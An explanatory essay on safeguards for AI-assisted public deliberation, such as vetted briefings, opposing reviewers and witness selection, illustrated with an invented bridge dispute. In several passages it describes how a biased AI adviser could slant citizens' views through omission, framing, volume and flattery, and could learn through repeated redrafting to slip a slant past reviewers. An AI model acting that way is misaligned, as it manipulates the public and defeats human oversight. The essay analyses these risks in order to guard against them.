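# Balanced briefings, rival advisers and randomized presentation as safeguards when AI informs public deliberation

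## What balanced information is for, and how an AI adviser can upset it

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen at random, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and give a judgment. A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after briefing and discussion. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write that an assembly typically has 50 to 200 people and that even well-funded deliberative polls stop at a few hundred.

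Members of these groups are rarely experts, so much depends on what the organizers tell them. Organizers try to keep that information fair by having people of opposing views vet the briefing, calling witnesses from different camps, and printing arguments for and against in voters' pamphlets. AI systems can now draft the briefing, answer members' questions or argue a case. Researchers have proposed two further safeguards for these uses. One is to have AI advocates argue against each other. The other is to randomly assign the framing and order of the information, so that different participants see different versions. It is uncertain how far a capable AI adviser that is biased toward one side could still move the result, even when all these safeguards work as designed.

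### From the lottery to the vote

Aldermouth, an invented town, has an old road bridge that needs repair. The council can spend £14 million to strengthen it for all traffic, or £5 million to keep it open only to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. It wants to know what residents would choose if they studied the options, so it convenes a mini-public.

Organizers invite a random sample of residents and then pick, from those who accept, a group that resembles the town. Computer scientists have written algorithms for this step, and at least 40 assemblies have used one, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). In a deliberative poll, participants answer questionnaires at the first interview, on arrival and at the end of the weekend, according to *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007). Even the questions give participants a little information, since the same plan can be worded as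 "close the bridge to cars" or "reserve the bridge for buses and walkers".

Before the event, all members receive the same written or filmed briefing materials. They then meet in small groups with trained moderators, where they also hear what their neighbours know or believe about traffic and trade. Each group agrees on questions to put to competing experts and politicians in a plenary session. What members learn there depends on who is on the panel and which questions reach it.

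An assembly takes longer to cover the same ground. In the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*, members first learn from a wide range of experts and stakeholders, then deliberate, and then draft recommendations in their own words. The public authority then responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. Over several sessions, members come to rely on summaries of what they heard and said weeks earlier, which gives an AI adviser another way to influence them. At the end, participants vote on the recommendations or, in a deliberative poll, fill in the last questionnaire.

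### Why organizers want balance

Most residents of Aldermouth have little reason to study bridges. The Center for Deliberative Democracy says in *Deliberative Polling* that citizens have little reason to put time and effort into learning about policy, which social scientists call "rational ignorance", and that conventional polls therefore record surface impressions. Fishkin and Luskin claim that the last questionnaire of a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if people knew much more about the issue and had discussed it with a much wider variety of fellow citizens.

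That claim is about a hypothetical town where everybody has read the briefing and attended the weekend. It holds only if the conditions were good, and James Fishkin, who devised the method, includes balanced information among his criteria for them. Suppose support for closing the bridge to cars rises from 38 to 57 percent. The council can't tell from the ballots whether the briefing was fair. If it was, an informed town would probably close the bridge. But if the briefing left out the ambulance route, the council has only learned what residents think when nobody mentions ambulances.

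The before-and-after design cannot separate the two cases either. Fishkin and Luskin read the difference between the first and last questionnaires as the effect of the entire treatment. That effect can be written as *L* + *S*, where *L* is the change that fair information and discussion would have produced and *S* is the push from unfair information. The questionnaires measure only the sum. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, researchers compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups. Such a comparison can rule out the week's news as the cause of a shift, but it still cannot separate *L* from *S*.

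So whoever controls the information can steer the result without tampering with votes. Any resulting bias may also spread, because researchers have begun to treat such results as a standard. *DeliberationBench* (2026) judges how large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) influence their users by comparing that influence with opinion changes in past deliberative polls. If one of those polls had relied on a lopsided briefing, a chatbot that pushed people the same way would score well.

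### The jobs an AI adviser can hold

Organizers have decent reasons to use AI. Trained moderators and venues cost money, and Enríquez and colleagues point out that an AI system adds little cost for each extra participant. There is also some evidence that AI can improve discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,173 people in 391 small groups. In one condition, participants first talked with a chatbot instructed to structure their reflection without directing it. Their discussions then scored higher on an index of discourse quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand (by 0.31 standard deviations) or had reflected unaided (by 0.27). An AI adviser, meaning an AI system that informs participants, has more opportunity to favor one side than a chatbot that asks questions, because it supplies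 content.

In Aldermouth, the adviser might draft the briefing. If it writes one document for everybody, people can read it beforehand and object. Some designs instead pick arguments for each voter from a collection too large for anyone to read through. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) observes that the organizer then no longer curates the briefing's balance, because a selection mechanism produces it for each voter in real time. The paper proposes selecting the arguments by fixed rules, not with a language model. A voter with a complaint can then point to a public label that looks wrong, without having to argue about what happens inside a model.

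The adviser might also answer members' questions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) envisage such an "expert on tap" in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* It would draw on a vetted set of documents or search the web. It matters a good deal whether members have another source of information. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) contrasts systems in which the chatbot is the main source with one in which everyone first gets the same briefing and the chatbot helps them question it. Members who have read a shared briefing can at least check the chatbot's answers against it.

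Even an adviser that only summarizes influences what the group believes it has agreed. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues discuss, takes the written opinions of a small group and generates candidate statements of common ground. It predicts how each member would rank the candidates and returns the winner of that simulated election. Members can criticize the statement and rank revised versions, but they are still choosing among wordings that the model produced.

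The system might also argue openly for one side, as an AI advocate. One product can serve several of these roles. CivicChats, a University of Chicago chatbot for voters facing ballot measures, has a mode that answers questions even-handedly, one that argues against the user's position and one that asks what values lie behind it, according to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* A user who picks the arguing mode knows to expect persuasion, which would be harder to spot in the question-and-answer mode.

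### Seven ways to slant

A slant is a consistent push toward one conclusion through selection, emphasis, framing, order or error. An adviser that errs in both directions is unreliable, but it has no slant. A slant need not be intended, since it can arise as easily from training data that nobody examined as from a developer's wishes. Suppose the Aldermouth adviser leans toward closing the bridge to cars.

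| Way to slant | What the Aldermouth adviser does |
|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out that ambulances would need four more minutes to reach the east bank |
| Emphasis | Opens with the £9 million saving and mentions the ambulances in a subordinate clause |
| Framing | Describes the plan as giving the bridge back to people, never as cutting a road link |
| Order | Always puts the case for closing where members will remember it best |
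| Volume | Offers twelve arguments for closing and three against |
| False claims | States as settled that trade will rise, though evidence from other towns conflicts |
| Adaptation to the listener | Talks to parents about the air at the riverside school and to taxpayers about the saving |

Most of these rows contain no untrue sentence, and a fact-checker could pass them.

Researchers have found that ordinary AI systems omit things even when no one asks them to. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 3,000 opinions and 4,500 ratings of AI-written summaries, and found that the summaries tend to under-represent minority stances. But Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion in its first statements, and gave the minority extra weight after the round of critiques.

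A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) follow the media scholar Robert Entman in tracing framing to which information is selected and how prominent it is made. They also cite earlier studies in which LLMs shifted opinions even when they were only meant to inform. In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants read AI-generated summaries that stressed either benefits or harms on four disputed topics. Their attitudes, intended behaviour and support for policies ended up closer to the summary's stance than those of a control group that saw no summary.

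In the same experiment, summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, though intentions and policy support showed no such difference. But going later can also be an advantage. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and another AI system drafted a shared budget. Agents that spoke later had more influence, possibly because the drafting system revised the budget during the discussion and late speakers were closer to the final version. An organizer therefore cannot neutralize order just by letting the weaker side go first.

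Agents in those simulations also pulled the budget closer to their person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages. The readers were machines, so the result may not hold for human members. But people have a weakness that Enríquez and colleagues list as correlation neglect. People treat repetitions of the same evidence as independent and grow too confident. Twelve arguments for closing the bridge may be four arguments in three versions. An AI adviser can easily produce the other eight, and Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) lists flooding a discussion with text among the dangers of LLMs in deliberation.

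The evidence on false claims is mixed. Peters and colleagues gave three recent models passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They scored the answers for faithfulness to the passages, impartiality, and whether the certainty expressed matched the evidence. In the German results, the models averaged 97 percent when the evidence was clear and 80 percent when passages contradicted each other. The models seldom praised or condemned a party, and lost points mostly for how certain they sounded. This is a problem for deliberation on contested issues, where the evidence usually conflicts. By contrast, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of news articles and finds them broadly accurate and less politically biased than the originals. Sceptical readers can check a news summary against the original article, but an answer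 to a question such as "will the shops suffer?" often has no original to check it against.

Unlike the rest, adaptation need not favour any conclusion at first. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) used a survey to measure how much approval an AI answer loses when it presents both sides instead of taking the person's own, and treats that loss as a sign of how tempted users would be to switch to a model that agrees with them. A developer who tunes for approval therefore has a reason to let the adviser flatter everyone. This becomes a slant once the adviser tailors its reasons to each person and all of them favour the same bridge. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-on-one coaching carries added risks of manipulation because it builds rapport.

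### When the verdict instructs the adviser

Some people want AI systems to follow the outcome of fair public procedures. Anyone who tries to give an AI system the right goals must first settle whose view of "right" applies, and reasonable people disagree about that. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he argued that AI should be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that because nobody can prove the rules correct, they have to be justified politically, by giving everyone affected a say. They doubt that this is enough alone and look toward combining expert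 judgment with public participation. The circularity problem arises when the AI system that must follow the public's verdict also informed the people who gave it. The verdict is then partly the system's own product, so the system can follow its instructions exactly and still have shaped them.

An AI adviser can shape what people want without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) draws on earlier work to argue that optimizing a system to satisfy people's future preferences rewards it for making those preferences easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we cannot tell from people's later satisfaction whether a system respected their agency or gained their compliance by shaping what they came to want. Civil servants have always briefed the people who instruct them too, but they do not usually advise every group at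 once, as an AI system could.

Procedures for steering AI already exist, and AI's role in them varies widely. When Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) held a deliberative poll on how AI should engage with its users, an advisory committee vetted the briefing on 38 proposals and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In one of the three processes they compared, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash interviewed each participant, spoke for them in a discussion with other agents, and wrote the resulting policy. Most participants said they would rather take part themselves.

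### What to ask of a safeguard

The same four questions apply to a vetted briefing, a panel of witnesses, a pair of AI advocates and a randomized order.

- What does it check? A board that reads Aldermouth's briefing checks a text. It does not check what a chatbot tells one member during the coffee break.
- Who does the checking? The shopkeepers' association has a motive to hunt for missing facts about trade, and knows where to look. A member who is new to the subject would have to know the missing fact already to notice its absence.
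- What can a capable adviser still do when the safeguard works? If the rule demands five arguments on each side, an adviser can comply and choose the five feeblest arguments against closing the bridge.
- How would anyone notice a failure? Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of 15 parties, as Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, recounts. The pattern appears only to someone who compares many recommendations. A voter with a single answer on the screen has nothing to compare it with, and neither does a member of a mini-public who sees only one conversation.

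## Briefing materials vetted by opposing stakeholders

In a deliberative poll, an advisory board of people with opposing views usually vets the briefing. Its members read the draft before any participant does and object to whatever they find wrong or missing. A slant can still enter the process before the board meets or after it has finished.

### From a list of proposals to a published text

Someone first has to decide which proposals participants will judge. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes briefings that cover the policy proposals prominent in discussion among elites. Before a national deliberative poll on natural gas in Tanzania, researchers and a local think tank settled on six broad policy questions after several rounds of discussion with experts and political leaders (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020, *Deliberative Democracy and the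 Resource Curse*). An option left out at this stage gets no arguments for or against it. If Aldermouth's council lists only the full repair and the bridge for buses, cyclists and pedestrians, residents won't learn from the briefing, however carefully it is edited, that a weight limit could keep the bridge open to cars but not lorries.

The organizers then draft the arguments. Fishkin and Luskin distinguish the purely factual information in a briefing from the arguments' empirical premises, which people can dispute. For example, it is a fact that ambulances use the Aldermouth bridge, but the claim that trade would fall if the bridge closed to cars is a premise, and a fair briefing attributes it to one side. Some teams consult widely while they write. In *Community perspectives on health AI*, researchers preparing a booklet on AI in healthcare held two focus groups with the public, interviewed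 physicians, patients, data scientists and others, and met community partners every week.

The draft then goes to the board. Under Involve's *Generative learning*, part of a set of standards for citizens' assemblies, the advisory group helps ensure that materials are accurate, comprehensive, balanced and unbiased. Organizers sometimes also appoint an expert lead, a respected and impartial specialist who advises on the materials and the choice of expert speakers. The drafters revise the text in response to objections and send it back for sign-off. In Tanzania, the text was the script of a half-hour film. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties contributed to and approved it.

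Film also helps people who read with difficulty. The last step is to publish the briefing, which Fishkin and Luskin describe as normal practice for deliberative polls. Anyone outside the board can then look for what its members missed. In South Korea, by contrast, the official documents on two public workshops held by the national health insurer remain closed to the public, according to *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops*, so outsiders cannot use them to check the workshops.

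### Fishkin's criteria and the gene-drive exercise

A vetted briefing is one condition among several. Fishkin, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, sets out twelve criteria, which come down to these:

- The sample resembles the population in its demographics and its starting attitudes, and is large enough to test both and to tell real changes of opinion from chance.
- Participants give their opinions in confidential questionnaires before and after deliberation, which limits the pressure to conform.
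- The briefing gives the strongest evidence-based arguments that anyone can find for and against each proposal.
- A balanced advisory board, representing different points of view, vets the briefing and also the proposals themselves.
- Video versions make the briefing accessible to less literate participants.
- Trained moderators lead small groups and stop anyone from dominating them, and the groups put questions to competing experts.
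- Researchers collect questionnaires and transcripts, ideally with a control group, so that the results show which options the public would support and for what reasons.

Fishkin illustrates the criteria with an exercise at Berkeley, where the physicist Saul Perlmutter's large class on science and society held a deliberative poll on gene drives. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would carry it. The students received a detailed briefing with arguments for and against several policy options, put questions to a balanced panel of scientists, and completed questionnaires before and after the exercise. The main argument for gene drives was that they could cheaply suppress mosquitoes that spread disease or pests that threaten crops. The arguments against were that eliminating mosquitoes would remove a food source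 for other species, and that modified insects could cross borders that no single regulator controls. Fishkin calls the exercise exemplary except that the participants were students rather than a random sample of the public. He does not say whether it had an advisory board.

In Fishkin's summary, the argument for gene drives is that mosquitoes kill more than 700,000 people a year by some estimates. The argument against them has no figure, because nobody can yet estimate the ecological risk. Both statements are accurate, but a reader may give a figure more weight than an unquantified worry. An ecologist on an advisory board might have asked the drafters to explain that the figure is missing because the risk is unknown, not because it is small.

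Giving each side equal space is not enough to meet the standard of "strongest arguments", because a briefing can fill one side's space with weak arguments. Judging strength takes knowledge of the subject, and the people who know the best arguments for a position are usually those who hold it.

Explanations matter most when participants know the least about a topic. *America in One Room* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) reports that during the 2025 deliberative poll in Pennsylvania, the share of participants who thought ranked-choice voting was too complicated to use rose from 16 to 46 percent. Most participants seemed unfamiliar with the system beforehand. They may have understood it and disliked it, but a clumsy worked example could also have caused some of the change. A supporter of ranked-choice voting would notice such an example sooner than a neutral editor would.

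### Why opponents make good reviewers

Suppose the Aldermouth board has six members, three from groups that favour closing the bridge to cars and three from groups that oppose it, and the draft briefing leaves out the four-minute delay for ambulances. The opponents of closure have a strong reason to object, and some of them live on the east bank and know the route. This process doesn't require impartial members, only that each side look after its own case.

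The board's protection against a given slant depends on how many reviewers have both the knowledge to spot it and a reason to report it. Suppose each of the six members independently has an even chance of noticing the omission. If all six would report it, it gets through only once in 64 drafts. But the three supporters of closure gain nothing by raising it. If they keep quiet, it gets through whenever all three opponents miss it, which happens once in eight drafts. That is still better than a single neutral editor with the same knowledge, who would miss it half the time. If one side sends a professional researcher and the other a volunteer with little time to read the draft, slants that favour the better-staffed side are more likely to survive.

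Participants can't easily vet briefings themselves. In a question-and-answer document from the Stanford Woods Institute, the organizers of a deliberative poll on climate change answer doubts about neutrality by citing the balanced advisory groups and participants' very high ratings of the briefings and experts. High ratings show that participants trusted the briefings and found them useful, but they are weak evidence that nothing was left out, because newcomers to a subject can hardly notice omissions.

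### What opposed reviewers miss

Opposing stakeholders expose only the facts that at least one of them wants exposed. Suppose both cost estimates for the Aldermouth bridge rely on a twenty-year-old survey of the foundations. The shopkeepers want the full repair and the cyclists want the cheaper option, so neither group gains by telling residents that both figures are guesses, and both may be unaware of it. People from upriver villages who cross the bridge to reach the hospital have no seat on the board, so they cannot object to anything in the briefing. Which groups deserve a seat is a separate problem.

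Giving every member a veto can make matters worse. Suppose the shopkeepers know of a town where trade recovered within a year of a similar closure, and the cyclists know of accident figures for paths shared by pedestrians and cyclists. Each group wants to keep out the fact that hurts its own case, so they can tacitly agree to omit both. The board's unanimous approval then reassures residents, even though the text lacks two relevant facts. Members who do not trade omissions may instead settle on wording so vague that nobody can object to it.

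A board whose members disagree about policy may still share assumptions that the public doesn't hold. The Tanzanian poll is a useful test of this because politicians and specialists approved the film and helped choose the questions. After deliberation, participants became more favourable to exporting gas, which economists recommended, and turned against paying gas revenue directly to households, which Tanzanian policy elites also opposed. These shifts could mean that the elites' shared view influenced the proceedings. But participants still strongly favoured spending the revenue over saving it, against economists' traditional advice. Both major opposition parties also supported some form of cash payment, so that proposal had allies with a motive to defend it. The results are consistent with participants hearing the arguments and accepting only some of them, but they don't rule out a shared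 slant on the points where participants and elites agreed.

The convener has more direct control, since whoever picks the board can pick a weak opposition. Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* that mini-publics vary in how they select and present evidence, and that people often worry that sponsors and organizers might use expert evidence to manipulate the process. Outsiders may not know who the sponsor is. An organization called Helena sponsored and convened the Pennsylvania poll, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of press coverage includes a radio report that an unknown wealthy sponsor had funded it. Anonymous funding makes it harder for outsiders to judge who might have wanted a slanted briefing, though it isn't evidence that the briefing was slanted. Involve's criteria include a partial remedy, which is to let assembly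 members choose at least some of the evidence or witnesses. Members can then look beyond the convener's selection, provided they know what to ask for.

### One agreed text or a section for each side

Organizers can reduce some of these problems by changing who writes what. They can require everyone on the board to approve a single text, or have each side write its own section. Suppose the Aldermouth briefing has to address whether closing the bridge to cars would hurt the shops, and only one nearby town has tried something similar.

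With a single text, the board might agree on this sentence: "Evidence on how such a closure would affect trade is limited and mixed."

With separate sections, residents would read two claims about the same town:

- For closing: "In the year after the bridge closed to cars, the number of people walking along the high street rose by 12 percent."
- Against closing: "In the same year, three of the eleven shops nearest the bridge shut."

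The agreed sentence is accurate and hard to misuse, but residents learn little from it. They learn more from the two partisan claims, which let them ask whether the extra walkers bought anything or whether the three shops were already failing. They also know that an interested party wrote each claim and can discount it accordingly. Neither side can block the other's best argument any longer, so the pressure toward bland wording disappears.

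When each side writes its own section, the side with the better writer gains an advantage, and a misleading figure goes uncorrected unless the other side sees it in time to reply. Nobody is responsible for including facts that embarrass both sides, so the old foundation survey would still go unmentioned. With one agreed text, a stubborn reviewer could at least have insisted on including it.

Fishkin and Luskin's distinction between facts and premises suggests a compromise. The whole board approves a short factual part with the costs, the traffic counts and the ambulance times. Each side then writes its own argument from those facts and can answer the other's. Someone with no stake in the outcome, perhaps an engineer from another county, adds a paragraph on what neither side has raised. The convener still has to choose a good engineer. The two sides may also dispute where facts end and premises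 begin, but residents could at least read about that dispute in the two arguments.

### How much the reading itself changes minds

A slanted briefing might seem harmless if people barely change their views after reading briefings. Researchers have tried several times to separate the effect of reading from the effect of discussion.

The largest of these experiments in the United States involved 1,338 people in four places. In *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) asked participants whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should ever set limits. Everybody received the same plain-language reading materials. The researchers randomly assigned some people only to read them at home and others to also take part in one of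 four deliberative methods. They measured what people learned by asking seven factual questions before and after.

| Group | People | Time | Contact with experts | Rise in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 377 | 1 hour at home | None | 8.1 |
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | 309 | 2 hours in person | None | 12.5 |
| Online Deliberative Polling | 262 | 5 hours by teleconference | Recorded answers from three | 10.7 |
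| Community Deliberation | 292 | 6 hours in person and online | Online discussion with two | 11.6 |
| Citizens' Panel | 98 | 20 hours in person | Live sessions with seven | 17.2 |

As a group, the people who deliberated improved by 12.3 points, about 50% more than the readers. Among the individual methods, only the brief deliberation and the Citizens' Panel beat reading by a statistically significant margin. The brief deliberation result is more informative because its participants met no experts and talked for only two hours.

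Attitudes changed less. On a five-point scale, agreement that medical research should count for more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient rose from 2.6 to 2.8 among those who deliberated and fell from 2.7 to 2.6 among the readers. Belief in the importance of knowing the evidence rose from 4.4 to 4.5 with deliberation and stayed at 4.4 without it. Views on whether evidence should override the preferences of patients and providers changed only in the Citizens' Panel, from 3.0 to 3.2. Every group that deliberated also discussed whether to send patients to busy regional hospitals with better results or to smaller local ones, but opinions on this did not change significantly under any method.

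The trial's groups differed in hours as well as in method, so the extra time spent on the subject might explain part of the Citizens' Panel's lead. About 91 percent of people assigned to reading took part, compared with 68 to 75 percent in the other groups, so those who came to a meeting may have been more motivated. The trial had no group that read nothing, so the 8.1 points might include some improvement from answering the same quiz twice. The convener also had influence over the trial. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal body, paid for it and helped to develop the question, and Carman and colleagues describe the use of medical evidence as central to the agency's mission.

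In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues included a control group that received nothing. They surveyed about 2,000 adults, showed the film to 702 of them, and invited 401 of those viewers to two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts. Weeks later, people who had only seen the film knew more about the gas discovery (by 0.13 standard deviations), but their opinions had not changed significantly on any of five policy questions. Among people also invited to deliberate, opinions changed by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on exports, cash payments and social spending, and by 0.14 on transparency. The film might have changed viewers' opinions for only a day or two. The experiment also does not separate the effect of talking with other citizens from the effect of hearing the experts.

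A smaller study in and around New Haven, Connecticut, found something similar in 2002. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, 133 people received a balanced briefing on two local issues, expanding an airport and sharing property tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first, and half discussed revenue sharing first. After this first session, those who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had only received the briefing on it had not changed theirs at all. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because participants had already heard a lot about it. In the preceding year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

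These studies agree that a balanced briefing adds knowledge but, by itself, shifts average opinion little. They don't show that a slanted briefing would have as little effect, because good arguments on both sides may pull readers in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, one-sided summaries moved readers toward the summary's position, although no discussion followed.

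A briefing also shapes the discussion that follows. Fishkin and Luskin write that moderators make sure the small groups air all the major arguments in the briefing document. So if the Aldermouth text contains four arguments for closing the bridge and one against, a conscientious moderator will bring up all five. Arguments missing from the text come up only if a participant happens to know them. Researchers attributed the change of opinion in the Tanzania and New Haven experiments to deliberation, but part of what people deliberated about came from the briefing.

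People can still read a balanced briefing selectively. Before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, researchers tested participants in a deliberative poll at the start, on arrival for the weekend of discussion, and at the end. Fishkin and Luskin report that in the weeks at home, supporters of the euro mostly learned facts that favoured it, while opponents learned facts that counted against it. During the weekend, each side learned the facts it had been avoiding. This is only one poll, but it suggests that discussion corrects for selective reading at home. Discussion can only do this with facts that someone brings into the room. Fishkin and Luskin list how much difference the briefing makes as a question researchers have yet to answer.

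### When an AI writes the draft or checks it

An AI adviser could improve this procedure. The volunteer from the smaller pressure group could ask it to search years of council minutes for ambulance times, and catch an omission that otherwise only a paid researcher would find. It could also draft versions of the briefing for people who read little English. But the same abilities can weaken the board in several ways.

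One is volume. The Pennsylvania questionnaire covered 65 proposals, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, which already meant many arguments to vet. An AI system can easily produce many more versions of any text. If it produces Aldermouth's 20-page briefing in five languages and at three reading levels, the board has 300 pages to approve. If six of those pages are slanted and the board reads 30 at random, it will miss all six a little over half the time. A limit on length would help, as would a rule that translators may only translate the approved text, so that the adviser cannot rewrite it.

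Thorough sourcing can also mislead reviewers. An AI system can attach a reference to every sentence, and a board that checks each one may find them all genuine. This confirms the claims in the draft but does not reveal which studies the system left out. A reviewer who starts from a polished, well-referenced draft may also stop asking what else it could have included. Before seeing any draft, each board member can guard against this by listing the facts that a fair briefing must contain, then comparing the draft with the list. A reviewer who asks the AI system to write the list loses much of the benefit.

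The six-member board's chance of missing the ambulance delay is one in 64 only if its reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all check the draft with the same model, and that model has an even chance of detecting the delay, their chance of missing it rises back toward one in two. The odds may be worse still if the same model also wrote the draft, because whatever caused it to leave out a fact could also cause it to overlook the gap. The shopkeepers still have a motive to find trouble, but their tool is likely to miss the same things as the drafter. Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap, but won't remove it if both models learned from much the same text.

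Repeated revision can also help a capable adviser get a slanted text past the reviewers, because each round of objections shows it what they notice. If it keeps redrafting until everyone signs, the procedure selects for a text that these six people accept. That text may be fair, or its slant may have moved to places where none of them look, such as the order of the arguments or the omission of facts that neither side wants to mention. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because those are the parts to which nobody objected. Organizers could measure the danger by planting known omissions in trial drafts and counting how many the board finds, with and without help from AI. They could also keep every draft and publish the changes, so that residents can see, for example, that the information about ambulances was added in the second version and removed by the fifth.

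## Expert witnesses and who chooses them

A board can review a full briefing before members see it, but it has less control over an expert witness, who decides on the day what to stress and how to answer questions. Organizers try to keep this evidence fair by inviting witnesses with different views and letting members question them. Whoever picks the witnesses can still slant the evidence, even if every witness is honest.

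### From invitation to questioning

In 2013 and 2014, researchers held three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. Each jury had 15 to 18 members, who heard evidence and then agreed on recommendations. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses for *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020) and compared the juries with nine other projects on environmental topics.

After a stewarding board agreed on a list of candidates, the organizers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses. Most of those who declined said they had no time. One of the seven was a member of the stewarding board, because the organizers could find nobody else. In New Brunswick, Canada, the organizers of a similar event on electricity approached 34 people to get seven.

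None of these projects paid witnesses for their time, so the people who accepted usually had another reason to take part. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is partly why neutral witnesses are so hard to recruit. Even when an organizer invites a balanced list of witnesses, the ones who accept may be those who care most about the outcome.

The organizers explained the witnesses' role to them and asked them to keep their talks simple. On the first Saturday, each jury heard five witnesses, who each spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. The witnesses answered leftover questions by email before the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated without the witnesses. Two organizers stayed in the room to remind jurors of what the witnesses and the handbook had said, which gave the organizers some influence too.

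The organizers asked for slides in advance, but no witness sent any, and nobody vetted the talks. Afterwards, three of the seven witnesses said the organizers should have screened the evidence. Each of the three thought their own evidence was sound and their opponents' was not.

### Explainers, advocates and people affected

A witness can explain the facts, argue for a position or describe personal experience. In Aldermouth, a bridge engineer might explain what strengthening the bridge involves, without recommending either plan. A shopkeeper might argue against closing it to cars. A woman from the east bank might describe waiting for an ambulance with her father.

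Each role calls for a different kind of fairness. The engineer should cover what matters to both sides. The shopkeeper may pick the facts that suit him if someone else can answer him. The woman can report what happened to her but not how often it happens, and members may give her story more weight than a table of response times.

The Scottish juries heard from two advocates for wind farms, two against, and one explainer who was meant to be neutral. Jurors found the explainer helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral. One witness complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". Each advocate shared a session with an opponent, but the explainer did not, so bias in his talk was more likely to go unanswered than bias in theirs.

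All the witnesses disliked the paired debates, and most thought the issue had more than two sides. About half would have liked jurors to hear from people who lived near a wind farm, but others thought such people were unqualified. The stewarding board had decided not to invite any, and Roberts and colleagues found that few of the other projects had invited them either. One witness said that to win people over to community energy, he would send somebody who had recently started a project, not an expert in a suit. He may well be right that such a person would be more persuasive, which is also a reason to ask who chose the witness.

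### Who does the choosing

Roberts and colleagues rank five ways to select witnesses, from the least to the most preferable:

1. The body that commissioned the mini-public recommends them.
2. An oversight panel recommends them.
3. The participants decide how organizers should find and select them.
4. The participants choose from a list of people who have agreed to appear.
5. The participants name the people they want to hear.

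The ranking rests on the principle that participants should have as much say as possible, not on a test of which method produces the most balanced evidence.

When officials choose expert witnesses, they tend to pick people they already know. These contacts may not cover every view, as Carson and Schecter point out in *Choosing Expert Speakers*, a note for the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organization that runs mini-publics. Even when officials choose fairly, the press and public are likely to suspect them of rigging the panel.

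A board of stakeholders or topic experts knows more people, but its members can share a blind spot. At an Australian conference on genetically modified food in 1999, participants asked to hear from an ethicist, a kind of expert the steering committee hadn't thought of. A board also can't make anyone turn up. In 2000, speakers from the drinks and packaging industries withdrew at the last moment from a jury on container deposits. To keep the evidence balanced, the organizers told the speakers on the other side to stay away and gave jurors a library of written material, so the jurors couldn't question speakers from either side.

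Participants have no policy to defend when they choose experts, but Carson and Schecter warn that they may ask for celebrities or for experts who agree with them. At the start they don't know which experts they need, and by the time they do, it may be too late to book them. In Aldermouth, members might ask for the head of the ambulance service only after the last hearing.

Choosing witnesses is harder for a large jury. In 2016, a 350-person South Australian jury on the nuclear industry chose its witnesses from 200 candidates, 160 of whom a stakeholder group had suggested. Carson and Schecter call the session where the jurors set priorities "somewhat-chaotic", but the jurors did add 40 names that the stakeholders had not put forward.

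### The Dutch climate assembly

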